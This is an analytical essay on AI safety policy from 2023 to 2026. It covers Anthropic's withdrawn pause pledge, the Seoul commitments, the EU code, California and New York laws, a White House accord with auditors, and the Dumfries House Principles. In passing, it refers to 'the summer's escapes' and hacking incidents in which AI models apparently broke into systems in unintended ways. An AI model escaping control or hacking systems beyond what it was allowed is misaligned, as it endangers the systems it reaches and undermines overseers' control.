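Anthropic published the first AI safety policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It had developed the idea with help from the outside evaluator now called METR. Anthropic promised that if a model could do certain dangerous things, such as give real help to somebody making a biological weapon, it would introduce stricter safeguards before going further. Each set of safeguards had a numbered AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic borrowed the levels loosely from biology laboratories,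 which still use a version of the containment scale that the NIH introduced for recombinant DNA.

Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which competitors would adopt similar policies and governments would then write them into law. Much of this happened. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, both with thresholds tied to safeguards. Days later, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish their own frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

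| Norm | Taken from earlier norms | New | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | numbered safety levels, from biology | thresholds, and a promise to pause | none |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies, December 2023 and May 2024 | thresholds tied to safeguards | their own lists of risks | none |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | company-written policies and the promise to stop | a deadline, and many more companies | none |
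| EU code of practice, July 2025 | company-written policies and thresholds | reports to a regulator, and outside evaluators in many cases | fines under the AI Act, from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | published company policies | reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers | up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | most of SB 53 | a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, a new state office | up to $1 million, then $3 million |

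Every norm in the table lets the company write its own safety policy. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their policies and follow them, but it does not specify how dangerous a model may be or impose a general duty to hold back a dangerous one. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have prohibited the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to California's law.

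As the idea spread, legislators kept the document but mostly left out the promise to pause. The EU code is a partial exception, because companies that sign it agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, though they write the criteria themselves.

The influence was weaker than Anthropic suggests. It wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed "within a few months", but Google DeepMind took eight months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks by early 2026. Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments. If the count is complete, about eight of them had missed the deadline by a year, and nobody had penalised them.

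### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

On 24 February 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth at the Pentagon, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy. PC Gamer quoted the deleted sentence, in which Anthropic had written that its levels "implicitly" required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. The magazine's coverage was critical, and *The Wall Street Journal* also reported the change, but the Pentagon's ultimatum was the bigger story that week.

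Anthropic gave several reasons, including that its thresholds had turned out to be vague. Claude now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company also wrote that the federal government had done little about AI safety and that some of the security it had promised for later levels might be impossible for one company to provide.

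The main argument was that if Anthropic stopped while others carried on, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. A firm that follows the strict rule alone is in this position. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

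The pledge had always been weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a catastrophe. The second let it loosen them whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if others did not match it, but it now starts from a lower standard that it will raise if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

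Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It added a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some that only its staff use. It also removed a threshold for models that could do all the work of a junior researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had made the model safe.

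Observers disagreed about how serious this was. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. Williams and Freund also disapproved at first, but decided that an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that other companies would copy the retreat without the new reports, and noted that Anthropic would largely be "grading its own homework".

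The change is evidence against the idea that safety norms simply lock in. Anthropic invented the norm, then withdrew its strictest part by publishing a new document. By July, the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, after four revisions in less than five months. The practice of publishing a policy has become more firmly established because California and the EU now have laws that depend on it, but a company can still change most of what its policy contains.

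More public attention might have prevented the change. Williams and Freund point out that the pause pledge increased the reputational damage a company would suffer from releasing a dangerous model, and a company has more to lose by breaking a promise that many people know about. But few of the customers who rallied to Anthropic that week are likely to have known that it had just withdrawn a different promise.

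### The accord of 29 September

The first important federal measure of 2026 came before the Hugging Face incident. In May, Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for an order on advanced models because he disliked the text and feared it would make America lose its lead over China. Fortune (2026) reports that he signed a version without a ceremony on 2 June. The order set up a voluntary process for companies to show the government their most capable hacking models so that officials could protect critical infrastructure.

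By late September the subject was far more prominent. On 29 September Trump and the heads or founders of several companies, including Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". OpenAI's president signed for his company. Most of the text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company promised four things:

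1. controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering hacking and biological and chemical threats
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor who assesses the same question
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but there is no penalty for breaking it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the company leaders had drafted the principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) pointed out that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

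| Term | Earlier version | What the accord changed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | company policies since 2023 | an explicit promise that models will not hack into systems in unintended ways |
| Internal checking team | Anthropic's compliance officer, since 2023 | the same kind of promise from all six companies |
| Outside auditor | outside evaluators in the EU code; yearly audits in a Californian bill, SB 1047 | a general promise from all six, with no rule on who qualifies |
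| Board committee | OpenAI's board safety committee, since 2024 | the same kind of promise from all six |
| Enforcement | fines in the EU and California | none |

The clause on hacking almost certainly comes from the summer's escapes, and it is the clearest effect of public attention on the text. Six companies have also voluntarily promised an auditor, which matters because California had failed to make audits compulsory. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required audits, on 29 September 2024, and signed the milder SB 53 exactly a year later.

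In another way, the accord is weaker than existing law. None of its four promises involves publishing anything or reporting accidents to the government, both of which SB 53 requires. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law over time. If Congress did so and also overrode state laws, as some members have tried to do before, the companies might face more auditing but disclose less.

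On the same day, opponents blocked a bill that would have made reviews mandatory. Trump had told an audience that morning that he would never "stifle" the technology, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made the House's earlier report on AI obsolete. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a stopgap for the federal law that Trump continues to oppose. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

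Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California, who supported starting with a voluntary accord, told the Associated Press that it balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety. Zuckerberg, another supporter, called it "a start". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that companies could police themselves, given the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought the real problem was the race between companies, which only liability and regulation could change.

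### The December deadlines and the King's principles

The accord had no dates. In early October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to oversee the subject. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and the Treasury secretary among its members. Emil Michael, who wrote the memo justifying Anthropic's blacklisting, is one of its vice chairs and now helps supervise a promise that Anthropic has signed.

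*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the force and the six companies agreed on 3 December. By 31 December each company should have an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish any work.

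LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding but notes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report in the news site Semafor that calls the accord "nonbinding". That word seems more accurate as long as no one has specified a consequence for missing a deadline.

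Still, dates make a promise easier to check. The Seoul pledge on outside testers had none, which helped to prolong the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The American companies accepted five dated tasks about nine weeks after signing. The Democrats had won Congress a month earlier, and the companies may have wanted something to show the new committees. The first deadline is tight, giving six companies four weeks to each find an outside organisation to review their work. In February Anthropic had argued that it could not yet have outsiders review its work broadly, because there were no well-established organisations to do it.

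The day after the Americans set their deadlines, King Charles held a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where he had met AI leaders in September. After that meeting, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs private discussions on international affairs, developed the text in confidential talks with people from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Microsoft.

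The Next Web's *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026) summarises most of the summit's ten principles: AI is an essential engine of human progress and should be safe, honest and transparent by design; caution at the frontier is common sense; humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest; and people should share the benefits and burdens fairly.

Nobody could fail an audit against these principles, partly by design. The Ditchley Foundation explains in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. It refers to people who "contributed" to the principles, while LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls the companies signatories, so the level of commitment is unclear. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation", according to The Straits Times'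 *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

The King's principles cover more subjects than the Seoul commitments but promise much less. At Seoul, the companies committed to set thresholds, publish a document by a certain date and explain what outsiders had done. The principles add the environment, work and education, which the Seoul text, focused on severe risks, mostly left out. These subjects worry the general public more than testing procedures do.

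### Does late attention only ratify what companies already do?

The accord and the Dumfries House Principles both support this claim. Companies helped write them, neither has a penalty, and most of the terms were familiar.

The claim also has academic support. In *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) use Kingdon's theory of policy windows to study what happened after the launch of ChatGPT. They treat the launch as a focusing event that further concentrated power in large technology companies. They add technology to Kingdon's three streams of problems, proposals and politics, and argue that the largest companies dominate this fourth stream and influence the other three. When attention arrives, the same companies can describe the problem, offer a solution and lobby for it. In a 2026 sequel, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*,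 they compare the companies with the individual entrepreneurs Kingdon described, who usually work on one proposal at a time.

The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them. Public attention to AI therefore brought in many more lobbyists working for companies.

Khanal and colleagues use "focusing event" loosely, since the launch of ChatGPT was neither a sudden harm nor a sign of one. They also can't show what would have happened without the launch. Large companies might have gained influence anyway because they owned the technology that governments wanted. NUS, the university where Taeihagh works, reports that he and his colleagues had expected more clashes between governments and these firms than they saw. The Anthropic case was a very large clash, though the government involved wanted fewer limits.

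The administration ratified the company policies even though other proposals existed. SB 1047 had contained compulsory audits, and opponents blocked a bill for mandatory reviews on the day of the accord. The three-week deadline could explain why officials used existing proposals, but they chose the version that the companies preferred.

The strongest evidence that attention did more than ratify safety norms is that OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September. The next day, Altman told CNBC that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause because it expected competitors to carry on. Altman's remark isn't binding, and halting a release is a smaller step than halting training. But OpenAI halted the release while the public was watching and no American rule required it to.

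### Limits on military use

Limits on military use of AI are the best test of whether public attention can overturn a settled norm, because companies set them on their own and changed them several times.

In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The protest led Google to let the contract expire and publish principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that breaks international norms. Google removed both promises in February 2025, with much less protest. OpenAI had deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms in January 2024, and a journalist at The Intercept noticed the change.

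Anthropic's two limits were different because they were in a contract with the customer they restricted, and the public learned of them only when the government was trying to remove them.

Public support did not save the terms Anthropic wanted, but it did push OpenAI to add a ban on domestic surveillance to its own Pentagon contract. About half of what Anthropic had wanted therefore ended up in OpenAI's contract, and only because customers could punish OpenAI for leaving it out.

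A contract between two parties can't lock in the way a shared standard does, because no other firm gains when Anthropic forbids something. In the ten-firm illustration, the Pentagon would be the large customer that makes one rule more valuable to every supplier at once. A law limiting military AI would bind the Pentagon as well as its suppliers. Polls on AI and military targets suggest the public may be ready for such a law, but the fight over Anthropic has so far been about whether officials may punish a company.

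Data protection is the better example of an overturned norm. Public attention reached the European Parliament while a bill was still under consideration, and the companies lost gains they had already made. In 2026, the American companies faced no comparable bill close to passing.

### Does attention produce blunt or partisan rules?

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (December 2024), the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht looked back at the two years after ChatGPT, when AI safety campaigners had thought a policy window was open. He concluded that they had tried to pass more than the window allowed. SB 1047 had failed and left behind an organised opposition, President Biden's executive order on AI was in danger, and the EU's AI Act was unpopular in the countries that mattered most to AI.

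He saw two reasons. The first was that campaigners wanted rules for systems that did not exist yet. The burdens, such as paperwork, came at once, while the benefits would be invisible for years. To justify the rules, campaigners had to describe frightening possibilities, and when studies suggested that current models gave little help to makers of biological weapons, people who had stressed that danger lost credibility. The second reason was their alliances. In Europe, safety campaigners ended up defending a huge law full of other groups' demands. In California, they had the support of an actors' union, which opponents could portray as wanting to slow AI down to protect its members.

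Leicht would have used the window to build expert institutions such as the AI Safety Institutes in Britain and the United States. Such institutions require little political capital and would have had the authority to advise when the next window opened.

Later events only partly support Leicht. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, as Leicht had feared. But the American institute was little safer than the order. In 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its job. The British institute survived, with "Security" replacing "Safety" in its name, and Google's testing arrangements with it became the most concrete issue in the Gemini dispute. Leicht counted the veto of California's SB 1047 as a failure, but a year later the state passed SB 53. Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice after the veto, and the narrower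 bill drew on their recommendations. The failed attempt may therefore have helped bring about the successful one.

Leicht thinks campaigners should wait until the danger is tangible, because rules based on speculation provoke opposition. Collingridge's dilemma implies that waiting makes the rules harder to change. Which view is right depends on how AI harms develop. Leicht accepts that his argument is weaker if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, without warning shots. It is stronger if harms grow gradually and expert bodies are ready to use them.

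In 2026 the bluntest results came from local voters, who opposed data centres in nearly every ballot measure on the issue. Blocking a data centre does not make a model safer, and may just move the construction elsewhere, as Trump suggested. Federal legislators also introduced some blunt bills, including one for a "kill switch" two days after the Hugging Face disclosure, but none had become law by early December.

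The evidence of partisanship is mixed, and Democrats and Republicans still agreed on some things after the election campaign. In November Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton asking for common security standards for AI agents. In early December the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposed a national regulator to Congress. His proposal included children's safety, disclosure and cybersecurity, and avoided the subjects that most obviously divide the parties. The new Congress will be a harder test of this agreement, because its Democratic majority can gain from investigating companies that signed an accord with Trump.

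### The case for making rules quietly

Some people think specialists write better rules without public attention. Specialists understand the technology, can admit a mistake without losing an election, and can revise a rule in weeks. The relaxation of the recombinant DNA guidelines after 1978 is a good example. Williams and Freund similarly argue that the AI industry should not settle too early on one approach and that it is good for Anthropic to keep revising its policy.

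The documents of 2023 to 2026 give this argument some support. Independent experts drafted the EU code over most of a year, with comments from about a thousand interested parties. It covers four named risks, explains when a company must bring in outside evaluators, and is far more detailed than the accord that Trump and the company leaders signed at the White House. The Seoul commitments were also more precise than anything that followed in the autumn of 2026.

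But the specialists working out of public view also wrote rules that companies could ignore. Several signatories missed the Seoul deadline, Google released a leading model without the report it had promised, and Meta declined to sign the EU code. Culpepper's argument about quiet politics would predict this, since nobody outside the field was watching closely enough to punish a company for breaking a promise. The specialists were also not always independent of the companies. Anthropic wrote the first policy, helped make it a standard, and then dropped the part that would have burdened it most.

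The EU code is hard to fit into either category. Specialists drafted it and few voters knew about them, but it was backed by law, and companies that did not sign had to show compliance another way. That suggests the useful contrast may be between rules with legal backing and rules without it, and that public attention matters mostly because it can lead to that backing. In America, the attention in September did not.

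Under the accord, much of the detail has gone back to specialists. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and to update their own safety standards as models improve. They also choose their auditors, and nobody has announced whether the auditors' findings will be public. Outsiders may find a late or thin auditor's report in 2027 as hard to notice as a missing model card was in 2025.
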